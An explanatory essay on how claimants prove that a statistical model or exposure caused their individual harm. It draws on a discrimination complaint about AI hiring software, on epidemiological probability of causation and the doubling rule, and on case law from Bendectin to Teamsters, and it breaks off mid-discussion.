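# Proving in court that a statistical model harmed one person

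## What a claimant has to prove

A statistical model is a rule, learned or estimated from data, that turns facts about a person into a score, a ranking or a prediction. Employers use such models to screen job applicants, banks to judge borrowers, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Often the organisation also sets a threshold score below which it rejects the person or flags the file. Researchers can often show that a model treats a group badly, but a person who sues usually also has to show that the model changed the outcome in their own case. It is often possible to prove one without being able to prove the other. Most of the legal rules for handling this gap are older than the software and come from disputes over drugs, chemicals, pay and hiring tests.

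A recent American case involves most of the difficulties of proving such harm. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed with state and federal agencies, gives the account of the claimant's lawyers. D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent, had worked five tax seasons for Intuit, which makes the TurboTax software, when she applied in 2024 for the next post up, Seasonal Manager. Intuit had her record answers to about a dozen video questions on a platform run by HireVue, a hiring-software company. An automated message rejected her in August, and an email in September advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

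D.K.'s lawyers say the platform can turn speech into text, which other AI systems then interpret and score. They cite research in which several speech-recognition systems did ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half their words wrong on average. From this they argue that the tool is likely to discriminate against deaf applicants and therefore likely discriminated against her.

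The weak point is the inference from the research to D.K.'s own rejection. The research measured transcription errors, not rejections, and the complaint does not say that the researchers tested HireVue's own system. But suppose a much better study showed that the software rejects 60 of every 100 deaf applicants and 40 of every 100 hearing applicants with the same qualifications, and that its handling of deaf speech explains the whole gap. Then at least 20 of the 60 rejected deaf applicants were rejected because of the way the software handles deaf speech, but as many as 40 would have been rejected anyway. All 60 received the same rejection email, and the study would not show which of them would otherwise have avoided rejection.

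Suppose the passing score is 70 and transcription errors lower each deaf speaker's score by five points. Without the errors, an applicant who scored 67 would have scored 72 and passed, while one who scored 50 would have scored 55 and still failed. The software put both at the same disadvantage but changed the result only for the first.

### The burden and the standard

American and British courts run adversarial proceedings, in which each side gathers its own evidence and contests the other's, and the judge or jury decides on what the parties have presented. Judges in much of continental Europe take a larger part in the inquiry. In both traditions the claimant ordinarily carries the burden of proof, so if the evidence leaves a point open, the claimant loses on that point.

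In a civil case, the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not to be true, a standard American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. This is lower than the criminal standard. A claimant can recover the whole loss if the court finds causation 51 per cent likely, but nothing if it finds causation 49 per cent likely.

The defendant holds nearly all the evidence that would change the estimate for one person: the recording, the transcript, the score, the threshold and the other applicants' scores. D.K. asked for her personnel file in October 2024, but the ACLU wrote that Intuit had shared only minimal documents by the time of the complaint. In the United States, a claimant can seek such records through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, but a judge may dismiss a claim that alleges too few facts before discovery has yielded much. Plaintiffs suing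 the hiring-software company Workday had got past that stage by June 2026, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Europeans face a similar difficulty. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes many algorithmic systems as black boxes, so opaque that people struggle even to assess whether they suffered discrimination.

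### Exposure, a wrong, and specific causation

Courts arguably first faced the problem of using group data to prove harm to one plaintiff in suits over drugs and toxic substances, and the terms they use come from those suits. General causation means that something can cause, or on average does cause, a kind of harm. Specific causation means that it caused this particular claimant's harm. The British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, which helped to establish general causation. Whether smoking gave one named smoker lung cancer is a question of specific causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for American judges, calls inferring specific causation "beyond the limits of epidemiology", but adds that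 courts have built up a large body of precedent for doing so anyway.

*Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example based loosely on litigation over Lipitor, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Ms. Jones takes the drug for several years and develops diabetes. Her expert can use studies of thousands of patients to argue general causation, meaning that the drug can cause diabetes. But Ms. Jones also had other risk factors: her age, a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent. The expert has to say whether the drug or one of these other factors caused her diabetes. There is usually little further science to consult, because scientists mostly study what effects a cause has, not what caused a particular person's illness. So the expert often goes back to the same group studies used to argue general causation.

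Carried over to a statistical model, the claimant's task has three parts.

**Exposure** means that the substance, or the model, actually reached this person or this person's case. In toxic cases, exposure is its own scientific discipline. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) gives it a separate guide, which covers how much of a substance entered the body and for how long. Exposure can also be disputed when the alleged cause is software. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment" in D.K.'s interview. If Friedman is right, studies of AI scoring are irrelevant to D.K.'s case. Intuit also denied the allegations and said that it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations. Software has a rough counterpart to dose as well, since a recruiter may never open a model's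 score, or may give it very little weight.

The **wrong** is whatever makes the defendant's conduct unlawful. It may be an error about the claimant, such as somebody else's criminal record in their file, a defect in the system, such as speech recognition that fails on certain accents, or discrimination, which has its own rules. Without a wrong there is no claim, however harmful the result, because some good candidates will lose out even when a model is lawful and well made.

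The claimant must then prove **specific causation**, meaning that the wrong caused the outcome. Courts normally use the but-for test, under which the wrong is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), said that to apply the test, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". His example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The cars would not have collided if either driver had avoided the mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause. Similarly, a weak answer to another question may have helped keep the applicant with 67 points under 70, but the employer cannot disprove causation by pointing to it, because she would have reached 70 without the transcription errors.

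D.K. has to compare her rejection with what would have happened if the same process had worked without the flaw. She cannot compare it with what would have happened if Intuit had used no software and let her manager choose, unless using the software was itself wrongful.

Legislatures sometimes relax the but-for test. Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination, has allowed a plaintiff to win by showing that a trait such as sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if the decision would have been the same without it. An employer who proves that it would have been the same still avoids paying damages. Other statutes keep the stricter rule. The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* describes a unanimous Supreme Court decision of March 2020 in a suit by a group of Black-owned media companies against the cable company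 Comcast. The Court held that plaintiffs suing under a civil rights statute of 1866 must show that race was a but-for cause, and that they carry this burden throughout the lawsuit.

### Two kinds of discrimination

The law protects certain traits, such as race, sex, age and disability, which lawyers call protected characteristics. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination based on them.

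Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer rejects an application because the applicant is deaf. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, an employer might give everyone the same voice test, which deaf applicants fail far more often, even though the job does not require it. EU law has a close equivalent called indirect discrimination. The standard European example of how software could discriminate indirectly is a system that rejects job applications from a disproportionate number of people of one ethnicity.

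Statistics about groups can establish disparate impact because the wrong itself concerns groups. The claimant first shows a gap in rates, such as a lender approving men and women for loans at different rates, the example used in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). The defendant can then try to justify the practice, and the claimant can answer that an equally effective practice would have produced a smaller gap.

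A disparate treatment claim concerns the reason for one decision about one person. Lopsided figures may help persuade a court that such a reason existed, but they are not the reason itself. The Supreme Court held in *Bostock* that the difference in treatment must be intentional, and that Title VII looks to the individual rather than the class. An employer who fires a woman because of her sex therefore cannot defend the decision by showing that he treats men and women equally well on average. Because intent is required, most algorithmic cases fall outside disparate treatment. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) makes this point about American law and contrasts it with the EU rule on direct discrimination, which looks to the grounds of a decision and so might cover many of the same cases.

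Disparate impact therefore looks like the natural route for someone in D.K.'s position, and her lawyers take it alongside others. The legal basis still existed when they filed. HR Dive reported that the federal employment agency had withdrawn its guidance on AI and discrimination, but that employers remained liable under the statute. A claimant who wins on group figures has shown that the practice is unlawful, but not necessarily that she lost the job because of it.

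The existence of a fairer and equally effective model shows that a group's disadvantage was avoidable, but not that a particular plaintiff's was. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* treats it as proof that the defendant needlessly subjected the plaintiff to a bad outcome. The same paper explains model multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models that decide differently about particular people. A fairer model could therefore accept many more deaf applicants than the old one did and still reject the plaintiff. To find out, somebody would have to run her file through it, and even then another fair model might give a different answer.

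One of D.K.'s claims avoids most of this. She says that she asked for human captioning so she could follow the questions, that Intuit pointed her to subtitles in the HireVue software instead, and that the subtitles were missing when she went to start the interview. Failing to provide a reasonable accommodation is itself a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. A claimant can prove it with emails and testimony, without statistics or access to any model. D.K. would still have to prove causation to get compensation for the lost promotion.

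### Harms that can be checked, and harms that cannot

Some decisions have a right answer that doesn't depend on the model. If a welfare agency's program calculates that a man owes 3,000 dollars and his payslips show that he owes nothing, he can prove both the error and the size of the harm without learning anything about the program. Medical care is similar but less clear-cut. If a program cuts a patient's hours of home care, a doctor who has examined the patient can testify that the patient needed them. Another doctor may disagree, but their dispute is about the patient's needs rather than the program.

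Other harms are comparative, as when a model ranks an applicant 40th and the employer interviews 30, or when it gives a video answer a middling score. No fact corresponds to the correct rank, so the only remaining question is what the model would otherwise have done. D.K.'s bonuses and good reviews are strong evidence that she was qualified, but they do not establish whether she would have ranked ahead of the other applicants, many of whom were presumably qualified too.

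Many cases combine an error that is easy to prove with an effect that is harder to prove. Suppose a background-check program attaches a stranger's conviction to an applicant's file, and the employer's ranking software moves the applicant down the list. The applicant can quickly prove the error from court records. Proving how the error affected the ranking requires a comparison, using the software, the applicant's file and very likely the competitors' files.

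### Three ways to define the loss

The proof gets harder or easier according to what the claimant says was taken away.

The largest loss an applicant can claim is the job itself. Suppose she proves conclusively that transcription errors kept her below the screening threshold, and suppose that one in four of those who pass the screening are eventually hired. With nothing else to distinguish her, the probability that she would have got the job is 25 per cent. She loses, because the civil standard of proof is more than 50 per cent. A hundred people in her position would together have lost about 25 jobs, but none of them could prove that they had lost one. To succeed, she needs evidence that she was a stronger candidate than average, such as D.K.'s years in the role just below the one she wanted.

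She could instead claim that she lost a chance of getting the job, valued at a quarter of what the job was worth. She would then have to prove only that she had the chance and that the errors destroyed it, which she can do on these facts. Whether a court will compensate her for a lost chance depends on the country and the type of case.

The least demanding definition of harm is the loss of a fair chance to compete. The US Supreme Court accepted it in *Northeastern Fla. Chapter, Associated Gen. Contractors of America v. City of Jacksonville* (1993), a case that did not involve software. An association of contractors challenged a Jacksonville, Florida, ordinance that gave certain minority-owned businesses preference in city contracts. The Court held that the association did not have to show that any member would have won a contract without the ordinance. It only had to show that its members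 were able and ready to bid and that a discriminatory policy kept them from doing so equally. A later court opinion, published by Justia, quoted the Court's description of the injury as "the inability to compete on an equal footing in the bidding process".

On that definition, both deaf applicants in the earlier example, with 50 and 67 points, have suffered the same injury, and a study of the software together with proof of exposure might come close to establishing it. But the Jacksonville ruling concerned standing, the right to bring a case at all, in a constitutional challenge to an explicit preference. A plaintiff who has standing on that basis can ask a judge to stop the practice, but to recover the salary of the job she did not get, she must still show that she would have been hired.

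## Population studies: what epidemiology says about one plaintiff

D.K.'s lawyers had to use a rate measured in a group to show what caused one person's loss. Judges in drug and chemical suits have dealt with the same problem for decades, using epidemiology, the study of how often diseases occur in populations and why. From an epidemiological study, an expert can calculate a probability of causation, which is the probability that an exposed person who fell ill would not have fallen ill without the exposure. The calculation is short, but American courts have disagreed since at least the early 1980s about what it proves.

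### From two rates to one probability

Suppose researchers follow 100,000 people who take a drug and 100,000 similar people who do not. Thirty users and ten non-users develop a certain disease. The relative risk, the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, is 3. Because the groups are otherwise alike, about ten of the users would have developed the disease without the drug. The other 20 are excess cases. If one of the 30 sues, and the court knows nothing that sets her apart from the other 29, the probability that hers is an excess case is 20 in 30, or 67 per cent.

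Write p1 for the rate among the exposed, p0 for the rate among the unexposed, RR for the relative risk and PC for the probability of causation. Then:

PC = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − 1/RR

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

At a relative risk of 2, a drug causes half the cases among the people who take it, so the odds that it caused any one of those cases are even. A civil claimant needs slightly better than even odds, so under the doubling rule a study supports an individual claim if the relative risk is above 2. In Doll and Hill's study, smokers died of lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers, which gives a 90 per cent probability that smoking caused any one smoker's death from the disease. A few diseases don't require the calculation. Asbestosis, for example, occurs only in people exposed to asbestos,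 so the diagnosis establishes the cause.

The rule depends only on the ratio of the rates, which can give odd results. A chemical that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million passes, but one that raises a risk from 10 in 100 to 19 in 100 fails, because the nine extra cases in every hundred people are only 47 per cent of the total.

### Why the answer is a range

The formula gives an exact answer only if the drug never protects anybody. To see why, it helps to separate two questions that Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate with a woman called Ann. Ann has a headache and wonders whether to take aspirin. In a large trial, 30 per cent of patients recovered with aspirin and 12 per cent without it, and those figures are all she needs to decide. Later, having taken the aspirin and recovered, she asks whether the aspirin cured her. The trial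 cannot fully answer that, because nobody can observe what would have happened to Ann if she had not taken it. (An engineer can sometimes put a stored job application through hiring software a second time with one thing changed. Nobody can do that with a headache.)

Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, apply the same percentages to a drug that kills. In their trial, 30 of 100 people who take the drug die, as do 12 of 100 who don't. Each person is one of four kinds: those who would die with or without the drug, those who would die only if they took it, those who would die only if they didn't, and those who would survive either way.

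If the drug saves nobody, all 12 people who died in the unexposed group would have died with or without it. The exposed group should contain 12 such people too, so the drug killed the other 18 of the 30 exposed people who died, and the probability of causation is 60 per cent. If the drug would instead have saved all 12 of the unexposed dead, then nobody in the trial would have died either way, so the drug killed all 30 and the probability is 100 per cent. The trial results are consistent with any probability from 60 to 100 per cent.

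For any pair of rates, the range is:

max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

The lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, or zero if the exposed did no worse than the unexposed. There is also an upper limit because everyone the drug kills would have lived without it, so its victims cannot outnumber the survivors in an unexposed group of the same size. With rates of 30 and 10 per 100,000, the range is 67 to 100 per cent. The upper limit falls below 100 per cent only when the outcome is common. If 90 of 100 exposed people and 50 of 100 unexposed people suffer it, the range is 44 to 56 per cent. Diseases are rarely that common, but rejections by hiring software often are. The figure of at least 20 in 60 for the rejected deaf applicants also comes from the lower limit.

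The doubling rule works in only one direction because 1 − 1/RR is a minimum for the probability of causation. A relative risk above 2 shows that causation is more likely than not, but a relative risk below 2 does not show that it is unlikely. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) makes the second point, citing the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. A claimant with no other evidence still loses, but that is because she carries the burden of proof, not because the study disproved her case.

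Sampling error widens the range further. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg discuss Mediator, a French diabetes drug that doctors also widely prescribed to suppress appetite. French health authorities attributed around 500 deaths over thirty years to it. One research team compared 27 patients who had unexplained heart valve disease with 54 who did not. Nineteen of the 27 had used the drug, as had 3 of the 54. A study that selects patients by whether they have the disease cannot yield a relative risk, but it can yield an odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when the disease is rare. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of a related drug, the odds ratio was 17, with a margin of error from 3.5 to 83. Another team examined the records of over a million diabetics and found a relative risk of 3.1, with a margin of error from 2.4 to 4.0.

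For a patient who resembles the people studied, the minimum probability of causation is 94 per cent in the smaller study and 68 per cent in the larger one. At the lower ends of the margins of error, these figures fall to 71 and 58 per cent, still above one half. A court could therefore reject the smaller study and reach the same verdict. The studies would be much less likely to agree if their estimated relative risks were close to 2.

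Knowing how a substance causes harm can lower the top of the range. Dawid, Murtas and Musio suppose that the drug kills only by causing an intermediate condition, which affects 25 per cent of exposed people and 2.5 per cent of unexposed people. Of those with the condition, 90 per cent die, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. These figures produce the same 30 and 12 deaths per hundred, but the top of the range falls from 100 to 76 per cent, while the minimum, which claimants usually rely on, stays at 60 per cent.

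### When the comparison misleads

All of this requires the exposed and unexposed groups to be alike apart from the exposure. Confounding occurs when another difference between the groups also affects the disease. Suppose pregnant women take a drug for severe nausea, and whatever makes the nausea severe also harms the foetus. Researchers would find more birth defects among the users' babies even if the drug were harmless, so with a relative risk of 3, the drug might have caused none of the excess cases.

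Confounding can also hide harm. Dawid, Murtas and Musio add to their trial a set of people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. Of 100 who took it, 18 died, and of 100 who refused it, 24 died. On those figures the drug looks protective, as could happen if healthier people tended to choose it. If Ann also made her own choice, she may not resemble the average person in the trial, so the trial alone supports no firm conclusion about her, but the two sets of data together do. According to the trial, 12 per cent of people die if nobody takes the drug, which would be 24 deaths among these 200 people. The 24 people who refused the drug and died account for all of those deaths. So none of the 18 users who died would have died without the drug, and if Ann is one of them, the drug certainly killed her.

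The general formula behind this result comes from the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl (2000). It requires that the people in the trial and the people who chose for themselves be the same kind of people, and that Ann made her choice in the same way as the second group. A claimant will seldom have data on both groups, but the example shows why a court should be wary of dismissing a claim just because a product's users did better than non-users.

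The lower limit still holds when a drug saves some people and kills others, but it can be far below the true probability of causation. Dawid, Murtas and Musio give figures that could arise from a gene carried by half the people in a trial. Among carriers, the drug kills 60 in 100, and none die without it. Among non-carriers, 24 in 100 die without the drug, and none die with it. Overall, the death rates are again 30 per hundred with the drug and 12 without, and the usual formula gives 60 per cent. But the drug killed every exposed person who died, because all of them were carriers. The formula's figure is too low because the lives saved among non-carriers cancel out part of the harm. A drug that killed exactly as many as it saved would have a relative risk of 1.

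**Earlier onset** creates a different problem, which Robins and Greenland analysed in 1989. A study may count how many people fall ill but miss that the exposure made them ill sooner. Suppose one person a year develops a disease in an unexposed town, and exposure would bring every case forward by a year. Over twenty years, researchers would count 20 cases in the unexposed town and 21 in an exposed one. The formula gives about 5 per cent, yet all 21 patients in the exposed town fell ill a year early because of the exposure.

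Nathan Schachtman, an American defence lawyer, disputes the practical importance of this. *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on his blog Tortini, argues that researchers can calculate relative risks for particular periods after the first exposure. That helps when an exposure concentrates cases in a short period. In suits over the swine flu vaccine in the early 1980s, a federal judge in California compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, within the same period after vaccination. A Michigan claimant whose symptoms began 17 weeks after the injection lost, partly because of the relative risk. In the example of the town, though, the two rates are the same in every year after the first, so dividing the study into periods would not help. Schachtman makes a better point about damages, that a defendant that made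 back pain start a year early should not pay for a lifetime of it.

Averages conceal differences between people. In an example that the 2011 edition of the judges' epidemiology guide took from Ofer Shpilberg and colleagues, an average relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for 10 per cent of people with a 1.1-fold risk for the rest. Based on the average, the probability that the exposure caused a claimant's disease is 33 per cent. But it is at least 80 per cent for a claimant from the sensitive tenth, and only 9 per cent for anyone else. A claimant whose test result places her in the sensitive tenth therefore has a strong case, even though the study's average risk seems too low to support it. Without the test, she can rely only on the average. Schachtman, writing on Tortini, insists that claimants must prove such subgroups exist, not merely suggest them, and that researchers with good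 reason to suspect one can study it separately.

### Bendectin

The doubling rule became established in suits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Parents whose children were born with missing or shortened limbs sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, and associated companies. At first the results depended heavily on the court. In 1986 the District of Columbia's local appeals court reinstated a jury's award of $750,000. Two years later the federal appeals court in the same city upheld a judge's decision to override a jury and rule for the company.

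The first of those cases, *Oxendine*, was still going ten years later, when an expert, Michael Bracken, testified that if Bendectin had doubled the risk, the overall rate of the birth defect should have dropped by 23 per cent after the company withdrew the drug. The rate had stayed about the same. His figure implies that around 30 per cent of pregnant women had been taking the drug. Doubling their risk would raise the total number of cases by 30 per cent, and withdrawing the drug would cut that larger total by 23 per cent.

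In 1990 a federal appeals court held in *DeLuca*, a suit over the drug Bendectin, that if New Jersey law required the family to show causation was more likely than not, and they had only their expert's epidemiological analysis, the relative risk would have to exceed 2. The rule concerned sufficiency, meaning whether the evidence could support a verdict. Another family's Bendectin suit reached the Supreme Court, which held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) that federal judges must check whether an expert's methods are scientifically valid before a jury hears the testimony.

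The case then went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 1995 it held that an epidemiological study could prove specific causation only if it showed that mothers who took Bendectin were more than twice as likely as other mothers to have a child with the defect. Testimony that the drug "increased somewhat the likelihood of birth defects" was not enough. This made the doubling rule a test of admissibility, so an expert whose only evidence was a relative risk of 1.8 might not be allowed to testify to the jury. The court did accept that a weaker study could count when combined with other evidence about the particular child.

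The Texas Supreme Court followed in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), requiring epidemiological evidence to show more than a doubled risk and rejecting isolated findings that other studies did not repeat. Claimants also had to show they resembled the people in the studies and rule out other plausible causes with reasonable certainty. Yet a Texas appeals court wrote the next year that no party had to produce a relative risk of 2, because *Havner* had declined to set strict criteria.

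The doubling rule is a common argument but not settled law, and courts elsewhere have departed from it in both directions. In 1984, a federal judge in Kansas refused to infer specific causation in a radiation case even from a relative risk above 2. In 1992, the Second Circuit reversed a federal judge in New York who had required a relative risk above 2 from a claimant who blamed asbestos for colon cancer.

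Courts still disagree about how far judges should go in checking experts. In July 2026 the Second Circuit ruled in suits by families who blame their children's autism or attention deficit disorder on the painkiller acetaminophen, taken during pregnancy. Tortini's *Acetaminophen Part 5* (2026), a hostile account of the ruling, reports that the court reinstated three of the families' experts, left two others excluded, and called a causal link "quite uncertain" without deciding whether there was one. These experts had testified on general causation, which a family has to prove before the cause of its own child's condition becomes an issue.

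### From a threshold to a list of conditions

American judges often learned the rule from the epidemiology guide in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. In the first edition (1994), Linda Bailey, Leon Gordis and Michael Green stated that the threshold for concluding that an agent probably caused a disease was a relative risk greater than 2. They qualified this by noting that a flawed study might overstate or understate the risk, and that a claimant might have received a larger or smaller dose than the people studied, or have some other cause in her history. Defence lawyers quickly adopted the sentence about the threshold.

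Later editions put more weight on the qualifications. According to Schachtman in Tortini's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence on Relative Risk Greater Than Two*, the second edition (2000) no longer gave defence lawyers a convenient quotation. The third (2011) says the doubling argument has "a certain logic as far as it goes", but requires that the study be valid and the claimant be similar to its subjects. It also requires that the exposure does more than speed up the disease, acts independently of other causes, and does not protect some people or kill them in another way before the disease appears.

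Schachtman thinks the list exaggerates the problems. He notes that defendants often accept the claimant's own study for the sake of argument and say that its relative risk of 1.5 is too small. His strongest reply is that doubts about averages can hurt claimants too, because if nobody may apply a group average to an individual, most claimants with only a population study cannot prove specific causation.

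The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), published on 31 December 2025, revised or replaced every earlier guide and added new ones on computer science and artificial intelligence. Schachtman compares the epidemiology chapters in *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (Tortini) and finds that much of the 2011 text remains. The main substantive change he identifies is a section of under four pages on genetic studies. Under the chapter, when a claimant carries a gene associated with her disease, a judge should ask whether the gene can cause the disease at all, whether its effect depends on the exposure, and whether it offers a rival explanation of her own illness. A judge could read the 1994 guide as offering one number to compare with 2, whereas the newer material concerns what must be known about the claimant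 before any number applies to her.

### Ruling out the other causes

Expert witnesses usually supply that individual information through differential etiology, a procedure for identifying the cause of one patient's illness by eliminating the alternatives. The expert first confirms the diagnosis, then "rules in" the substance by showing that it can cause the disease, and finally "rules out" the other possible causes in this patient. In Ms. Jones's suit over Lipitor, the other possible causes include her age, weight, blood pressure and diabetic parent.

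Judges often call this differential diagnosis, but that term refers to how a doctor decides which disease explains a patient's symptoms. Doctors are trained to do that, but Sanders and colleagues argue that skill at identifying diseases does not carry over to identifying their causes. Treatment often does not depend on the cause, so a doctor may treat diabetes well for thirty years without needing to know whether a drug caused a particular case. They write that lawyers invented differential etiology and that few scientists have even heard the term "specific causation".

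Their main criticism is that courts treat the procedure as logical deduction, as though an expert could rule out causes until one remained. That works only if the list of possible causes is complete and only one of them can be responsible. Many diseases have causes that nobody has identified, and an expert cannot rule out an unknown cause by examining the patient. Causes also combine. Dawid, Musio and Murtas imagine a man called Ted, who smoked for twenty years beside a busy, polluted road and has lung cancer. Smoking and pollution may both have been necessary for his cancer, just as a weak answer and a transcription error may both be necessary for one rejection. The probabilities that each of them caused it can add up to more than 100 per cent, so showing that one probably did does not prove that the other did not.

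The remaining inference is statistical, and the effect of ruling out other risk factors depends on how the causes interact. Suppose that, without Lipitor, 20 in 100 people with Ms. Jones's risk factors would develop diabetes, compared with 2 in 100 people with none of them, and that the drug adds 5 cases per 100 in both groups. The probability of causation is then at least 5 in 25, or 20 per cent, for Ms. Jones, and at least 5 in 7, or 71 per cent, for a patient with no other risk factors.

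But the drug may instead raise everybody's risk by a quarter. The rates then become 25 and 2.5 per hundred, and the figure is 20 per cent for both patients, so ruling out the other factors would make no difference. An expert would need another study of groups to find out which pattern is correct, because examining Ms. Jones cannot show it.

The same uncertainty affects a well-known example in the 1994 guide. Genes account for half of all cases of a disease, and a study finds a relative risk of 1.5 for some chemical. Of every 15 exposed patients, five are ill because of their genes, five because of other background causes, and five because of the chemical. If genes are ruled out for one patient, the chemical accounts for five of the remaining ten cases. The guide concluded that a relative risk just above 1.5 might then be enough. That conclusion holds if the chemical acts independently of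 the genes. If it instead multiplies each person's existing risk, the chemical's share of cases stays at 33 per cent after genes are ruled out. Schachtman's remedy is a study that measures the relative risk among people without the gene. Such a study would settle the point but may not exist.

Failing to test for an obvious alternative cause can weaken a claimant's case. In August 2025 an Illinois jury found for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim in a suit by a patient who blamed the heartburn drug Zantac for their colorectal cancer. The patient had not been tested for a genetic mutation that could have explained the cancer. Juries do not usually give reasons, so how much the missing test mattered is unknown.

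Sanders and colleagues do not want courts to abandon individual causation, and they offer guidelines rather than a fixed standard of admissibility. They think the amount of scientific support an expert needs before testifying is partly a question of policy, and that judges should at least explain how much they require. They also mention the more drastic option of barring experts from testifying on specific causation and leaving the inference to the jury. The jury would then have the same group studies but less help interpreting them.

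### Is 67 per cent proof?

Even if a study is perfect and the claimant matches its subjects exactly, one objection remains that more statistics cannot answer. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave its best-known form in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In his example, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent, which meets the civil standard as courts usually state it, yet almost nobody thinks the organiser should win.

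A companion example is based on a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night and she could not identify the bus. In the classroom version, she sues a company whose blue buses make up 80 per cent of the buses in town, and that figure is her only evidence. The highest court in Massachusetts rejected the original claim, writing that the mathematical chances perhaps "somewhat favor" the claimant but that this was not enough. In a 1987 Bendectin case, a federal appeals court likewise distinguished between chances that somewhat favoured the family and proof that met the civil standard.

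*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, 2012) proposes that the evidence in these claims is not sensitive to the truth. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had paid, the witness who says she saw him climb the fence would probably not be saying so, but the head count would be the same except for one person. A study of drug users is also insensitive, because the published relative risk would be the same if Ms. Jones's diabetes had come entirely from other causes.

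Enoch, Spectre and Fisher then argue that courts should not care about sensitivity for its own sake. They say a legal system that accepted more mistaken verdicts in order to use sensitive evidence would be making a fetish of knowledge. They think incentives matter more. If a court will hold a spectator liable based on the head count whether or not he pays, the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

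The incentive argument favors population studies of drugs much more than head counts, because a company's decisions affect the relative risk. If it makes the drug safer, or warns off the patients most at risk, later studies should find fewer excess cases and claimants will have weaker claims. The evidence would be the same whatever happened to Ms. Jones, but it depends on whether the drug is dangerous, and the company controls that danger. The uncertainty is also narrower than in the rodeo case, where nobody can say whether the spectator did anything wrong. A claimant who has proved exposure and a wrong by the company still has to prove only that the drug harmed her.

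Another reply is that individual evidence is less special than it seems. Jurors trust an eyewitness partly because people who claim to have seen something are usually right, which is also a generalisation about a group. Ignoring good statistics also leads to more mistakes. If all 30 patients in the original example sue, the court makes 10 mistakes by believing them all and 20 by turning them all away.

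Some statisticians object to any step from the group to the individual. The 1994 guide describes an opaque container in which 60 per cent of the balls are blue. Suppose one ball has been drawn and hidden behind a screen. For a frequentist, who understands probability as the frequency of an event over many trials, it makes no sense to say that this ball is 60 per cent likely to be blue, because it either is blue or isn't. Courts can hardly reject the calculation for this reason, because in every civil case they have to decide whether a past event is more likely than not to have happened, which means assigning a degree of belief to a single event.

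The doubling rule's treatment of defendants is harder to justify. At a relative risk of 3, a company that loses to all 30 patients pays for 10 illnesses it did not cause. At 1.9, it causes 9 of every 19 cases among its customers but pays for none if the patients' only evidence is the study, however many people buy the drug. Paying each patient in proportion to the probability of causation would correct both errors. Most American courts have resisted this, while British courts have made an exception for one asbestos disease.

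## Workforce and sentencing statistics: from a pattern to one person

In a drug case, a claimant whose only evidence is a population study loses if the relative risk is too low, because she carries the burden of proof throughout. American employment law sometimes shifts that burden. Once the evidence shows that an employer routinely discriminated, the employer has to show that a particular applicant was not a victim.

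### Presuming that each applicant was a victim

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The federal government had sued T.I.M.E.-D.C., a trucking company whose long-distance drivers earned more than its local ones. Of its 1,828 long-distance drivers in March 1971, eight were Black and five were Hispanic. Of the company's white drivers, 62 per cent had long-distance jobs, compared with 7 per cent of its Black and Hispanic drivers.

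Witnesses also described more than 40 incidents of discrimination. Feliberto Trujillo, who worked on the company's loading dock in Denver, applied for a long-distance driving job in 1967. A personnel officer told him that he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano, and that the company knew of no Chicano drivers in its system.

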